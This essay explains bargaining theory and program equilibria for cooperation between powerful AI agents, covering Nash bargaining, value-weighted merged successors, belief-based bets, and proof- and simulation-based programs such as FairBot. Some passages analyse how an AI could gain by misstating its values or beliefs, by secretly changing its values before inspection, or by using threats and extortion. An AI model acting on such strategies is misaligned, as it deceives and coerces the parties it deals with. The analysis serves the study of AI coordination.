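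In Nash's example, Bill and Jack own nine objects between them and have no money. The product of their gains is highest when Bill gives Jack a book, a whip, a ball and a bat in exchange for a pen, a toy and a knife. By Nash's utility numbers, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. Maximising the sum of their gains would instead favour Bill giving up only the book for the same three objects, which would gain him 18 and Jack nothing. A successor could reproduce Nash's trade by multiplying Bill's utilities by 5 and Jack's by 12 before adding them, but nobody could have known those weights before working out the deal.

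The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, a well-known 1975 alternative to Nash's rule, gives each side the same fraction of the most it could gain. Suppose two parties divide 100 star systems, get nothing without a deal, and value every system equally, except that A has no use for more than 50. Nash's rule gives them 50 each. The most A could gain is 50 and the most B could gain is 100, so Kalai–Smorodinsky gives A about 33 and B about 67, which is two-thirds of each party's maximum.

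*The Geometric Importance of Side Payments* explains that the two solutions agree when the frontier is a straight line. Both also ignore how much each side has at stake. In the post's example, as commenters explain it, Alice can cash each of 100 tokens for a cent, while Bob can cash each for $10 million. Without side payments, both rules split the tokens equally, leaving Alice with 50 cents and Bob with $500 million. If Bob can pay Alice, he can cash all the tokens and give her half of the billion dollars. A commenter objected that this gives Bob no credit for his far better exchange rate. Superintelligent parties could make such payments with a resource they both value, but they might have the same disagreement about how to split the gains.

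Neither rule can be called the only rational one. Tatur (2024), in *On bargaining norms as solutions to cost–minimization problems*, looked for the norms that a society could sustain most easily when people can break them at a cost. Depending on the technology assumed, the answer was Nash's solution, Kalai–Smorodinsky, an equal split of money or something else. Two parties could therefore each follow a respectable theory of fairness and still make demands that add up to more than is available.

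Stuart Armstrong tried to build power into the weights. In *Gains from trade*, he imagined a galactic republic meeting a slug that owns at most one leaf. His rule sets each party's utility at 0 if the two don't cooperate and 1 if it has complete control of the other's decisions, and then maximises the sum. The republic can gain at most a leaf, while the slug can gain a galaxy, so scaling both gains to 1 gives the republic's preferences nearly all the weight.

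In the comments, Dai found that if Alice has slightly more than Carol and both have linear utility, the rule gives Alice everything. Another commenter pointed out a worse problem, which is that Alice may have reason to turn down extra resources. If Alice has 11 units and Carol has 10, Alice should refuse an offer that gives her 5 more and Carol 7, because Carol would then be ahead and would get everything. Armstrong defended the rule by arguing that a party that doesn't know whom it will meet gains more on average from a rule that sometimes makes it worse off. Dai answered that this depends on whom it expects to meet. He thought that the parties generally have to choose an acceptable outcome first and derive the weights from it if they want to guarantee that nobody loses.

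### Lying about values

Nash assumed that bargainers know each other's preferences. If they don't, each has a reason to misstate its own. Suppose A's utility is the square root of its share of the universe, B's is linear in its share, and neither gets anything without a deal. Nash's solution gives A a third. If A can convince B that its utility is also linear, it gets half.

Under Armstrong's rule, an AI can gain by pretending to be easily satisfied, whereas under Nash's rule it gains by appearing insatiable. Dai gave an example in which Alice and Bob each own 1 unit, Alice's utility is linear, and Bob can benefit very little from anything beyond what he has. The rule scales up Bob's small possible gain until it outweighs Alice's, and he ends up with 1.9 of the 2 units.

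AIs that inspect each other's code might detect a lie about their values, but an AI could change its real values before the inspection. It would have to judge the change by its old values, and might make the change if it expected to gain more from the bargain than it lost by pursuing a slightly different goal.

### Weapons and the fallback outcome

A party also does better if the fallback is good for it or bad for the other side. Nash's original model limited this effect by assuming that neither party could affect the other without its consent. In *Two-Person Cooperative Games*, Nash (1953) extended the theory to parties that can make threats. In *A Dynamic Reinterpretation of Nash Bargaining With Endogenous Threats*, Abreu and Pearce (2015) gave this version a firmer foundation and applied it to long relationships with contracts, where enforcing a threat is less of a problem.

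In the war from the previous section, the paperclip AI could expect 54% of the universe and the thumbtack AI 36%. Peace saves the 10% that war would destroy. With linear utilities, Nash's bargaining solution splits this saving equally, so the paperclip AI gets 59% and the thumbtack AI 41%, close to Alexander's 60–40 split.

Suppose the paperclip AI invents a weapon that would cut its rival's expected result from war to 16%, without improving its own. The saving from peace grows to 30%, and each side gets half of it. The paperclip AI now gets 69%, ten percentage points more than before, even though it will never fire the weapon. If the thumbtack AI has an equally harmful weapon, the division returns to 59–41, and both have spent resources on weapons without increasing their shares.

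The pseudonymous writer Diffractor gives a monetary example of the same incentive in *Less Threat-Dependent Bargaining Solutions??*. If Alice gains a way to hurt Bob that costs her nothing and that he would pay $1,000 to avoid, the standard solution entitles her to $500. Parties who expect to bargain this way have a reason to keep inventing worse ways to hurt each other.

With three or more parties, some can also threaten to make a deal without the rest. Ray and Vohra (2024) derived a solution in which these threats set minimum payoffs that the final deal must meet, instead of changing the fallback from which everyone measures their gains.

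*Comparing Bargaining Solutions in the Shadow of Conflict* (Anbarci, Skaperdas and Syropoulos, 2002) models how much two parties arm before they bargain over disputed land. Each divides its labour between guns and production, and they then split the land by a rule both know in advance. They can't make enforceable contracts about guns. If the parties are alike, each gets half the land whatever the rule, so the guns are wasted. They still arm most when the rule splits the gains from avoiding war equally, less under Kalai–Smorodinsky, and least under "equal sacrifice", where each gives up the same amount from the best result it could have had. Equal sacrifice gives the least importance to what would happen in a war.

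Garfinkel and Syropoulos (2017), in *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource*, added trade and Nash's solution. Their equations give the following results for one case with moderate gains from trade (an elasticity of substitution of 3 between the two sides' products):

| How they settle the dispute | Share of resources each spends on arms |
|---|---|
| War | 50% |
| Equal split of the gains over the fallback | 41% |
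| Nash's solution | 37% |
| Equal sacrifice | 31% |

When the gains from trade are large enough, the equal sacrifice solution removes the incentive to arm altogether, which Nash's solution never does. These rankings apply to similar parties, but Anbarci and colleagues found that when the parties were different enough, there might be no rule that both preferred. A much stronger AI would have little reason to accept a rule that ignored its strength.

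### Is it bargaining or extortion?

One response is to reward real contributions but not threats. Slepnev considered the difference between bargaining and extortion the hardest part of the problem to define. Armstrong suggested distinguishing the two by comparison with the status quo, which an offer improves and a threat worsens, but someone still has to establish what the status quo is.

*Factors of extortion scenarios* gives an example in which Alice's fair share depends on what counts as the fallback if she and Bob don't agree. Each has $10,000. Alice can press a button that wipes out Bob's savings but costs her $500, and she demands $1,000 not to press it. If the fallback is that both keep their money, there is nothing to bargain over and she deserves nothing. If the fallback is that she presses the button, she would have $9,500 and Bob nothing. Evenly splitting the $10,500 saved by not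 pressing it would leave her with $14,750, so her demand for $1,000 is modest by comparison.

Diffractor suggested counting only what each party would do in its own interest if talks failed. Alice wouldn't pay $500 to ruin Bob for no benefit, so her threat to press the button doesn't count. This handles pure spite well. It does much less for the weaker side in a war of conquest, because the paperclip AI would want to seize the thumbtack AI's stars if they had no deal. There can also be several self-interested fallbacks, with no obvious way to choose between them. And if an AI could bind itself to press the button, its threat would be real.

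Diffractor later devised a solution under which a party gains nothing from the power to destroy another party's utility unconditionally. A party can still benefit from threatening to punish only particular choices, but its reward depends on what it stands to gain rather than on how much harm it can do.

### Could the parties price in a threat without building it?

In another online exchange, someone worried that a paperclip maximiser would arm itself to make shutting it down more damaging. The reply was that it wouldn't need to, because it and its rival could predict the arms race, the war and each side's losses, and set their successor's weights accordingly. If the paperclip AI could have built a weapon that would destroy half of its rival's utility, the successor would give paperclips more weight.

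That would avoid the need to build the weapons, but the AI with the nastier hypothetical weapon would still get 69% instead of 59%. It also requires the AIs to reach a deal before either has armed. In the economic models, the parties arm because they can't make binding contracts about arms. Secure joint construction might provide such a contract, but only after the AIs meet. An AI that expects to meet a rival from another galaxy may have to prepare for centuries before then, and it can't be sure the rival will accept a forecast of the weapons it could have built in place of real ones.

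The two sides must also agree on what each could have built. A side with a secret advantage, as Japan had in 1904, may lose that advantage by explaining it. The defender of the reply proposed that B bind itself to give A a larger share if an agreed procedure confirmed A's claim. A critic pointed out that B might have to reveal its own secrets to show that it was bound. Both would then need a neutral arbiter that could see everything and control all the relevant resources, so they would almost have to merge before they could bargain.

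## What if the parties disagree about the facts?

The weighted sum works as described only if the parties agree on how likely each outcome is. In 2008 Dai gave an example of two AIs that refuse to merge because they disagree. They find an alien safe with a combination lock and can try to open it the next day for $1 per attempt. Each AI values the contents at 3 and the best other use of a dollar at 2. Each is 90% confident in its own guess at the combination, but the guesses differ because the AIs have different priors, the probabilities they assigned before seeing any evidence.

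Acting alone, each AI would pay to try its guess, since 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 is more than 2. If they merge the night before, their successor averages their priors. If each AI thought the other's guess had almost no chance, the successor gives each guess a probability of 0.45. A try is then worth only 0.45 × 3 = 1.35, so the successor keeps both dollars. Each AI foresees that merging would leave it with 2 instead of the 2.7 it expects from acting alone, so both refuse to merge.

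A better way of averaging wouldn't help, because the two guesses can't both be right. A successor that treats them equally can give each at most a 50% chance, so a try is worth at most 1.5.

### Why pooling beliefs fails

Economists had already found that this problem is general. In *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979) studied groups that form shared beliefs using only their members' beliefs, and shared values using only their members' values. They proved that if the pooled beliefs must respect any unanimous belief and the group's choices must be Pareto optimal, the group has to copy one member's beliefs and ignore everyone else's.

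Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian aggregation*, got a similar result without assuming that the group handles beliefs and values separately. Suppose the group follows standard decision theory, as its members do, and adopts any strict preference they all share. Then, under some technical conditions, the group must take either its beliefs or its values from a single member. If the group must also follow its members when some have a strict preference and the rest are indifferent, it can't meet all these requirements unless the members share their beliefs or their values.

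So the parties have to accept either a successor that sometimes rejects a plan they all prefer, or one that isn't an ordinary expected-utility maximiser.

Several economists have weakened the unanimity condition. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* applies it only to choices where everyone's beliefs are the same, and finds that society can then average both beliefs and values. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, also wanted the group to revise its beliefs correctly as evidence comes in. Given some mild conditions, this requires adding the members' values but combining their beliefs geometrically, by multiplying probabilities instead of adding them. Either method might suit a society that has to decide on its members' behalf. But Dai's AIs can refuse to merge, and under both methods their successor would leave the safe shut.

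### Betting on a cake

*Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017) keeps the unanimity condition and changes the successor. In its example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake between them. It can give either of them the whole cake or each of them half. Both value a whole cake at 30, half at 20 and none at 0. Neither cares what colour the cake is, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green.

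If the robot always halves the cake, each gets 20. Suppose instead that it gives Alice the whole cake if it's red and Bob the whole cake if it's green. Alice expects 0.9 × 30 = 27, and so does Bob. Both prefer this policy, which works like a bet.

A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of Alice's and Bob's utilities can't carry out this bet. If Alice's weight is below one-third, the robot gives Bob the whole cake whatever its colour. Between one-third and two-thirds it halves the cake, and above two-thirds it gives Alice all of it. At exactly one-third or two-thirds, two options tie and the robot could use the colour to choose between them, but at least one of the two people would still have an expected utility of no more than 20.

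Critch and Russell proved that a policy is Pareto optimal only if it follows a different rule. For some pair of starting weights, *w*<sub>A</sub> and *w*<sub>B</sub>, the successor must always choose the action with the highest value of

*w*<sub>A</sub> × P<sub>A</sub>(*o*) × E<sub>A</sub>[U<sub>A</sub>] + *w*<sub>B</sub> × P<sub>B</sub>(*o*) × E<sub>B</sub>[U<sub>B</sub>].

Here *o* is everything the successor has observed, and P<sub>A</sub>(*o*) is the probability of those observations under A's prior, given the successor's actions. E<sub>A</sub>[U<sub>A</sub>] is the utility A would expect from the action after seeing *o*. The successor thus judges each party's utility by that party's own beliefs, and multiplies each party's weight by how well its beliefs predicted what happened.

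Suppose Alice and Bob both start with a weight of 0.5. If the cake is red, Alice's weight becomes 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 and Bob's becomes 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05. If it's green, they are the other way round. The robot's options then score as follows:

| Decision | Score if red | Score if green |
|---|---|---|
| Whole cake to Alice | 13.5 | 1.5 |
| Half each | 10 | 10 |
| Whole cake to Bob | 1.5 | 13.5 |

The robot therefore carries out the bet. If Alice and Bob had each been only 60% sure, it would have halved the cake, which both would have preferred because a 60% chance of 30 is worth only 18.

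The proof begins before the successor starts work, when each party judges a complete policy by its own expected utility. The parties can mix policies by tossing a coin, so by the ruler argument from the previous section, any Pareto-optimal policy maximises some fixed weighted sum of the two expected utilities. Each expected utility is itself a sum over everything the successor might observe, and each term includes the probability that the party gives to that observation. Once the successor has made an observation, only the terms that match it still matter, and each party's fixed weight is in effect multiplied by the probability that party gave to the observation. If the parties share the same beliefs, these probabilities are equal, so the weights never shift relative to each other and the result is the same as Harsanyi's.

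*Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (Critch, 2017), an earlier version of the work, gives another example. Alice is 90% sure that the Four Horsemen of the Apocalypse will appear tomorrow, while Bob is 80% sure that they won't. Starting from equal weights, Alice ends up with about 82% of the total weight if the Horsemen appear, and Bob ends up with about 89% if they don't.

### Does the rule open the safe?

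Whether either AI loses by merging depends on what the two AIs want, and Dai didn't say who would get the safe's contents. If each AI wants them for itself and pays for its own guess, neither loses by merging. The successor judges A's guess by A's beliefs and B's guess by B's beliefs, so each guess is worth 2.7 to the AI paying for it, and the successor tries both. If A's guess opens the safe, A's weight rises far above B's, because B had thought this almost impossible, and A gets the contents.

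Now suppose the AIs have the same utility function, so neither cares who owns the dollars or the contents. With equal weights, A's guess is worth half of 2.7 plus half of roughly nothing, which is 1.35 again. The successor tries neither guess, but the AIs have no reason to object, since separately they would have spent two dollars, worth 4, to get contents worth 3. Dai's example may therefore be a problem only if the AIs want the contents for themselves, and Critch and Russell's rule fixes it in that case.

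### Is the bet a real gain?

The bet produces a total utility of 30 whatever colour the cake is, while halving the cake produces 40. Alice and Bob each expect to gain from the bet only because each thinks the other is wrong about the colour.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, argued that unanimous agreement shouldn't count for anything when people's reasons for it contradict each other. In his example, everyone in a poor, traditional country wants a bridge to its richer neighbour. Some want it because they think it will sweep away a way of life they consider backward. Others want it because they think it will leave their way of life intact and add a few conveniences. Mongin held that an international organisation shouldn't take their agreement as a reason to pay for the bridge.

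That is a good argument about what an outside judge should do, and a guardian might well refuse to allow such a bet. It is weaker for parties deciding whether to merge, because each has to rely on its own beliefs and will prefer a successor that settles the bet to one that doesn't. Critch pointed out that parties who reject shifting weights are turning down an improvement they both want.

But two superintelligent agents might not disagree for long. Critch and Russell call it a "critical" assumption that each party knows the other's beliefs, knows that the other knows its own, and so on, and still doesn't want to change its mind. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two agents with the same prior can't disagree in this way. If A and B differ only because they have seen different evidence, they can resolve the disagreement by sharing that evidence honestly, so only a difference in their priors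 would last.

Private evidence can make even unanimous beliefs misleading. In another of Mongin's examples, two people each draw a ball from an urn that contains many black balls and a few white ones, and each sees only their own. An observer asks them whether the number of white balls drawn is even. If both drew white balls, each will think the other probably drew a black one and will therefore answer that the number is probably odd. The observer can infer from their answers that both balls are white and the number is even. A successor that adopted their shared opinion would be wrong. If they hear each other's answers before merging, they can correct the mistake themselves.

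The parties may also bargain over sharing evidence. Critch suggested that Alice might accept a lower weight in return for information that Bob has and she doesn't. He also warned that the parties might misreport their beliefs. A NIPS 2018 reviewer of a later paper on the same theorem was more hopeful, and thought that parties would want to provide an accurate model because the rule rewards good predictions.

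The cake example shows that this isn't always so. Suppose the starting weights are equal, Bob is still 90% sure of green, and Alice is really only 70% sure of red. If she reports honestly, she gets the whole cake if it's red and nothing if it's green, so she expects 21. If she claims to be only 50% sure, she still gets the whole cake if it's red. But if it's green, her weight is just over a third of the total, so the robot halves the cake. Her expectation rises to 27, while Bob's falls from 27 to 18, less than he would get if the robot always halved the cake. The parties would therefore need a way to check each other's beliefs as well as their values.

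### A party that keeps losing

A successor that runs star systems for millions of years will make a huge number of observations, and small differences in how well the parties predict them will compound. Suppose A and B start with equal weights, and A assigns a 60% chance to each thing that happens, while B assigns it 50%. After ten observations, A's weight is about six times B's, and after fifty it is about 9,000 times B's. With the utilities from the cake example, B would get nothing after only four observations.

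B would have agreed to all this in advance, because it expected its own beliefs to predict better. The successor also updates B's beliefs on the evidence, and once they give the same predictions as A's, the weights stop shifting. But B regains lost weight only if its predictions become better than A's.

Desai, Critch and Russell (2018), in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, tested a simple version of such an agent. It moved around a small grid representing a frozen lake, with one goal for each party. The party that wanted the agent to reach goal 1 believed that every move would work as intended, while the party that wanted it to reach goal 2 believed that it would slip on 20% of its moves.

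In a world without slipping, the agent first headed for goal 2, then turned towards goal 1 after eight successful moves. The party that expected slips had given those eight successes a probability of about 17%, so the other party's relative weight had grown about sixfold. In a world with slipping, the first move went wrong. The weight of the party that had ruled this out fell to zero, and the agent went to goal 2.

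Desai and colleagues also estimated how much reward the losing party would expect at each step, by running 100 simulations based on that party's beliefs. In the world without slipping, its expectations stayed high until the agent turned, then fell sharply. In the other world, the losing party could see after one move that the agent would never reach its goal. These were tiny worlds, and the party that lost everything at once had been certain of something false, which a sensible agent would avoid. But even a party that isn't certain can lose nearly all its weight if it predicts worse than its rival for long enough.

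Desai and colleagues noted that losing parties "may be tempted to end cooperation". Critch and Russell thought that bets could make agreements more attractive, provided the parties still upheld them after the bets were settled. Dai's die roll between two countries has the same problem, since the loser has a reason to go to war anyway. A party that admits its predictions were bad still wants its own goals achieved, so it would rather have its old weight back. It could act on this only if it still existed and controlled resources after the merger.

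### Agents that don't update

When someone raised Critch's result in the 2019 discussion about coordination between AIs, Dai replied that it might not apply to every kind of agent. He expected AIs that can merge to use decision procedures that are "closed under" merging, meaning that merging two such agents produces another of the same kind. He suspected that updateless decision theory might have this property, but he hadn't spent much time on the question. He also set aside uncertainty about logical facts, such as a distant digit of pi, which Critch's result doesn't cover either.

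An updateless agent chooses a single policy for everything it might observe, and keeps judging that policy from its starting point rather than re-evaluating it after each observation. An updateless Alice would have preferences about whole combinations, such as "I get the cake if it's red and Bob gets it if it's green". She would give what she gets if the cake is red nine times as much weight as what she gets if it's green, and Bob would do the reverse. A successor can add up these preferences with equal, fixed weights, and it will choose the same bet as before.

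The parties would still bet, and Bob would still get nothing if the cake was red, but the successor is now the same kind of agent as the parties that built it. An updateless Bob wouldn't want to back out after losing, because he would still judge the policy as he did at the start. This would reduce the temptation to leave, but only if each party could be sure that the other really was updateless.

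Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, found a similar way around the impossibility results. The impossibilities disappear if the value of an outcome can depend in any way on the state of the world, as when the robot cares more about Alice's share if the cake is red. But then an agent's choices no longer reveal its probabilities. When Mongin added conditions that fixed the probabilities, some of the impossibility returned.

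The more recent *Geometric UDT* applies bargaining to a single agent's beliefs. It divides the agent's prior into hypotheses and treats each as a party. The fallback is to update in the ordinary way, and the agent chooses the policy with the highest product of the hypotheses' gains over that fallback. In the cake example, by contrast, the parties still have to bargain over the starting weights. Critch noted that a policy that serves only one party is also Pareto optimal, so his theorem doesn't guarantee that both do better than their fallback.

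Critch thought the hardest remaining problem was the theorem's assumption of a clear boundary between the successor and the world around it. That assumption fails if other agents can copy the successor or simulate its decisions.

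## Can agents that read each other's code cooperate without an enforcer?

A merger requires the parties to hand over everything they own. If agents can read each other's code, they may be able to cooperate while remaining separate. We assume for now that each agent runs the code it shows, which is a large assumption.

In a program game, each player submits a computer program, which receives the text of the other player's program and then chooses its own player's move. A program for the Prisoner's Dilemma might always defect, or it might cooperate only if the fifth character of the other program is an "a". The payoffs are the same as before (3 each if both cooperate, 1 each if both defect, and 5 for the defector and 0 for the cooperator if only one defects). A set of programs is a program equilibrium if no player would gain by replacing only its own.

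A's choice can now affect B's, unlike in the ordinary game. If A replaces a cooperative program with one that defects, B's program can read the change and defect too.

### Programs that recognise copies

The simplest cooperative program follows the rule "if the other program is identical to this one, cooperate; otherwise defect". If A and B both submit it, each gets 3, and either would get at most 1 by submitting anything else. The pair is therefore a program equilibrium, for much the same reason as in Dai's construction-service game, but here the programs make the comparison themselves. (The program needs a copy of its own text to make the comparison, but programmers have long known how to write code that reproduces itself.)

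Several people found this program independently. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) traces it to Preston McAfee in 1984, J. V. Howard in 1988, Ariel Rubinstein in 1998 and Moshe Tennenholtz in 2004. Tennenholtz introduced the term "program equilibrium". *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) calls the program CliqueBot because it cooperates only with its own clique.

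CliqueBot is a checkable version of an older argument, which Douglas Hofstadter called superrationality. In that argument, two equally rational players in the same situation should reach the same decision, so each should cooperate, knowing that the other will too. Those players can't be sure how alike they are, but CliqueBot can check by comparing the two programs character by character.

But requiring an exact match makes cooperation very fragile. In AXRP's *Caspar Oesterheld on Program Equilibrium*, a podcast interview, Oesterheld points out that a single extra space in one of the programs is enough to make both defect. They also defect if one program states the same rule in a different order, as "if the programs are different, defect; otherwise cooperate". Parties that can talk beforehand can agree on the exact text, but agents that wrote their programs before they met almost certainly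 won't match. A player could add a list of other acceptable programs, but someone would have to decide in advance which ones to include.

Looser text checks are easy to fool. Daniel Filan, who hosts the podcast, took part in a tournament where many entrants searched the opponent's code for a particular string and cooperated if they found it. Oesterheld recalled that the winning program in an earlier tournament contained the right words but defected anyway.

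### Programs that look for a proof

Slepnev found a way for programs to cooperate without being exact copies of each other. His program follows the rule "cooperate if you can prove that the other program will cooperate with you; otherwise defect". Barasz and colleagues, who published the result with his permission, call the program FairBot.

FairBot looks for its proofs in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. These axioms can describe computer programs because any program can be encoded as a number. If the axioms prove only true statements, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

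FairBot defects against a program that always defects, because there is no proof that such a program will cooperate. It cooperates with a program that always cooperates, because there is a short proof that the program will do so. When two FairBots play each other, each one's choice seems to depend on the other's, and either mutual defection or mutual cooperation would be consistent with the rule.

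FairBots do cooperate with each other, because of a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955. For any statement S, if the axioms can prove "if S is provable, then S is true", then they can prove S itself. For most statements, that if-then statement is just as hard to prove as S, so the theorem doesn't let mathematicians prove whatever they like. The statement that two FairBots cooperate is an exception because the programs act on a proof of it, which makes it true.

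The argument works even if two people wrote the FairBots in different programming languages:

1. Let S be the statement "both programs cooperate".
2. Suppose S is provable. Then it is provable that the second program cooperates, so the first finds a proof of this and cooperates. The second program cooperates for the same reason.
3. So if S is provable, S is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, and Peano arithmetic can prove it.
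4. By Löb's theorem, S is provable.
5. Each program therefore finds the proof it is looking for, and both cooperate.

The argument for cooperation relies mainly on Löb's theorem, so it helps to see why the theorem is true. Logicians can construct a sentence L that refers to itself: "if L is provable, then both programs cooperate". Suppose L is provable. Anyone with a proof of L can check it, and so can also prove that L is provable. Combining this with L gives a proof that both programs cooperate. The programs act on that proof, so they do cooperate. This shows that if L is provable, both programs cooperate. That statement is L, so we have proved L. L is therefore provable, and both programs cooperate.

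The same reasoning can't lead two FairBots to defect, because FairBot searches only for proofs of cooperation. The pair is also an equilibrium, because FairBot cooperates only with programs that cooperate with it, so no program can get more than 3 against it.

### Should a program cooperate with a pushover?

FairBot cooperates with a program that always cooperates and scores 3, when it could have scored 5 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw, and give a joke example. Someone with a cold can go out and infect their friends or stay at home. The virus could in principle mutate into something much worse, but it won't. This can be described as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus always cooperates by not mutating, but nobody feels obliged to cooperate in return by spreading it.

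An alternative program, PrudentBot, cooperates only if it can prove that the other program cooperates with it and defects against a program that always defects. A program that always cooperates fails the second condition, so PrudentBot defects against it. PrudentBot still cooperates with FairBot and with other PrudentBots.

The second test needs an extra axiom. FairBot defects against an agent that always defects because it finds no proof that the agent will cooperate. To prove that FairBot will do this, PrudentBot has to rule out a contradiction in the axioms of arithmetic, since contradictory axioms would prove everything, including that the agent cooperates. Arithmetic can't prove its own consistency, so PrudentBot takes it as an axiom.

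No program can do best against every opponent, because for any program X, somebody could write another that cooperates with everything except X. Barasz and colleagues also describe a TrollBot, which rewards programs for cooperating with a constant defector. They thought such opponents were unlikely to arise naturally, but couldn't find a satisfying definition of optimality that excluded them.

### What if the programs have limited time?

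The original FairBot isn't strictly a computer program, because no general procedure can tell whether a statement has a proof. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (Critch, 2016) fixed this by having FairBot search only for proofs of up to *k* characters. Critch proved a version of Löb's theorem for proofs of limited length, and showed that two of these limited FairBots cooperate if *k* is large enough. The result also covers other programs that cooperate whenever they find a short enough proof that the opponent will, provided they allow for the length of the opponent's code.

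If the limit is only ten characters, a program can't even prove that a constant defector will defect.

Critch, Dennis and Russell (2022), in *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs*, report asking about 100 computer science graduate students and faculty to predict what two limited FairBots would do. After five minutes of discussion, about 95% wrongly predicted that the searches would run out and both would defect. The most common reason was that a proof would have to show that the first program proves that the second proves that the first proves, and so on without end. The sentence L avoids this regress by referring to itself.

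It's less clear that such programs are practical. Searching for a proof by trying every possible string in order takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof. Critch and colleagues pointed out that programs that happened to try the right proof first would finish in a fraction of a second, and expected that a cleverer search could make two FairBots cooperate on an ordinary computer, though this might be harder the more the two programs differed.

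A program also has to be clear enough for other agents to prove things about it. If its code is too convoluted, FairBot may find no proof that it will cooperate and so defect, even though the program would have cooperated. This gives designers a reason to write readable code. But it is a problem for agents built from large neural networks, since it may be impossible to prove much about what a network will do.

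### Programs that run each other

An agent doesn't need a proof of what another program will do if it can run that program. The simplest version of this fails because if A's program runs B's and B's runs A's, neither ever finishes.

*Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) solves this problem with a little randomness. Its program, ε-grounded FairBot, cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how the opponent's program would play against ε-grounded FairBot and copies the opponent's move.

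Suppose A and B both submit this program with ε set to 0.1. A's program usually runs B's, which usually runs A's, and so on. Each run has a 10% chance of cooperating immediately instead, so the chain contains ten runs on average and has about a 0.5% chance of containing more than fifty. When a run cooperates without simulating anything, the run that started it copies the cooperation, and so does every run before that, so the two programs always end up cooperating.

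The method resembles tit for tat, a strategy for repeated games that cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move. The innermost simulation corresponds to the first round. Oesterheld showed how to turn other strategies for repeated games into programs for a one-round game in the same way.

If ε is too large, the opponent can gain by defecting. Suppose A submits ε-grounded FairBot and B submits a program that always defects. A's program cooperates with probability ε, giving B 5, and otherwise copies the defection, giving B 1. B expects 5ε + (1 − ε) = 1 + 4ε, which is less than 3 as long as ε is below one-half.

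But B may do better by defecting only some of the time. If B's program cooperates with probability *p*, then A's program cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)*p*, and B expects

1 + 4ε + (3 − 5ε)*p* − (1 − ε)*p*².

When ε is 0.4, always defecting earns B 2.6, but cooperating five-sixths of the time earns about 3.02, slightly more than the 3 for always cooperating. B can gain because A's program copies a simulated run of B's program, and the real run may come out differently. For full cooperation to be B's best choice, the formula must still be rising, or at least level, when *p* reaches 1. Its slope there is 1 − 3ε, so ε can be at most one-third. (If the temptation payoff were 4 instead of 5, as in Oesterheld's 2022 note, the limit would be two-thirds.)

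In some games a single simulation isn't enough, however small ε is. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2025), in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, give an example in which player 1 can keep $3 or send it to player 2. If player 1 sends it, the money doubles to $6, and player 2 can keep it all or return $4. Suppose player 1's program sends the money if one simulated run of player 2's program returns the $4. If player 2's program keeps all $6 a quarter of the time, it receives the money three-quarters of the time and keeps an average of $3 each time. Its average payoff is therefore $2.25, more than the $2 it would get by always returning $4.

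Player 1 can prevent this by running player 2's program twice and sending the money only if both runs are fair. A program that is greedy a quarter of the time then earns player 2 only about $1.69 on average. Player 2 does best by submitting a program that is always fair. That program doesn't need to simulate anything, so the extra run doesn't create a regress.

Unlike proof, simulation works on programs nobody understands. But each run uses as much computing power as the opponent's own decision would. If the opponent is superintelligent, a chain of ten runs could take a great deal of computing power.

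### Do the different programs work together?

If two designers had never met, one might choose proof and the other simulation. Oesterheld (2022) showed that their programs would still cooperate, again using Löb's theorem. If FairBot can prove that ε-grounded FairBot will cooperate, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, so does ε-grounded FairBot, either immediately or by copying FairBot. So if there is a proof that ε-grounded FairBot cooperates, it does cooperate. By Löb's theorem, such a proof exists, so both cooperate.

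PrudentBot needs a small change to cooperate with ε-grounded FairBot, which fails PrudentBot's original second test because it sometimes cooperates with a constant defector. Oesterheld's version of the test only requires the opponent to defect against a constant defector with a high enough probability. The table below compares the programs, assuming no limit on proof length.

| Program | When it cooperates | Against a reworded copy of itself | Against a program that always cooperates |
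|---|---|---|---|
| CliqueBot | The other program is identical | Defects | Defects |
| FairBot | It can prove that the other will cooperate with it | Cooperates | Cooperates |
| PrudentBot | It can prove the same, and that the other would defect against a constant defector | Cooperates | Defects |
| ε-grounded FairBot | With probability ε, or if a simulated run of the other cooperates | Cooperates | Cooperates |

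Any two of the last three programs form an equilibrium in which both players cooperate, but CliqueBot and any of the others defect against each other. The last three therefore avoid the main objection to CliqueBot. Their designers don't have to agree on the text of a program or even on a general method, but they still have to aim for the same outcome.

### When understanding leads to defection

Löb's theorem can also produce defection. Critch and colleagues describe a program, usually called CupodBot (short for "cooperate unless proof of defection"), that cooperates unless it can prove that the other program will defect against it. When two CupodBots with long enough searches meet, both defect. A proof that both will defect would make them defect, so by Löb's theorem the proof exists and they find it. This happens even though CupodBot seems kinder than FairBot, in that it cooperates by default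 and never defects against a program that would have cooperated with it.

Critch and colleagues think something similar could happen to human institutions. Two organisations might cooperate only because neither understands the other well enough to predict that it will defect. If they became more transparent, each might correctly conclude that the other was about to defect. Critch and colleagues therefore suggest that organisations adopt a rule like FairBot's before they open themselves to inspection.

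Two organisations that already followed such a rule could inspect each other and sign a statement predicting that both would cooperate. Each organisation's own rules would require it to cooperate once it knew that the other would, so they wouldn't need a contract or a court to enforce it. This is an analogy rather than a theorem about organisations, because staff can ignore their organisation's rules, whereas a program can't ignore its code.

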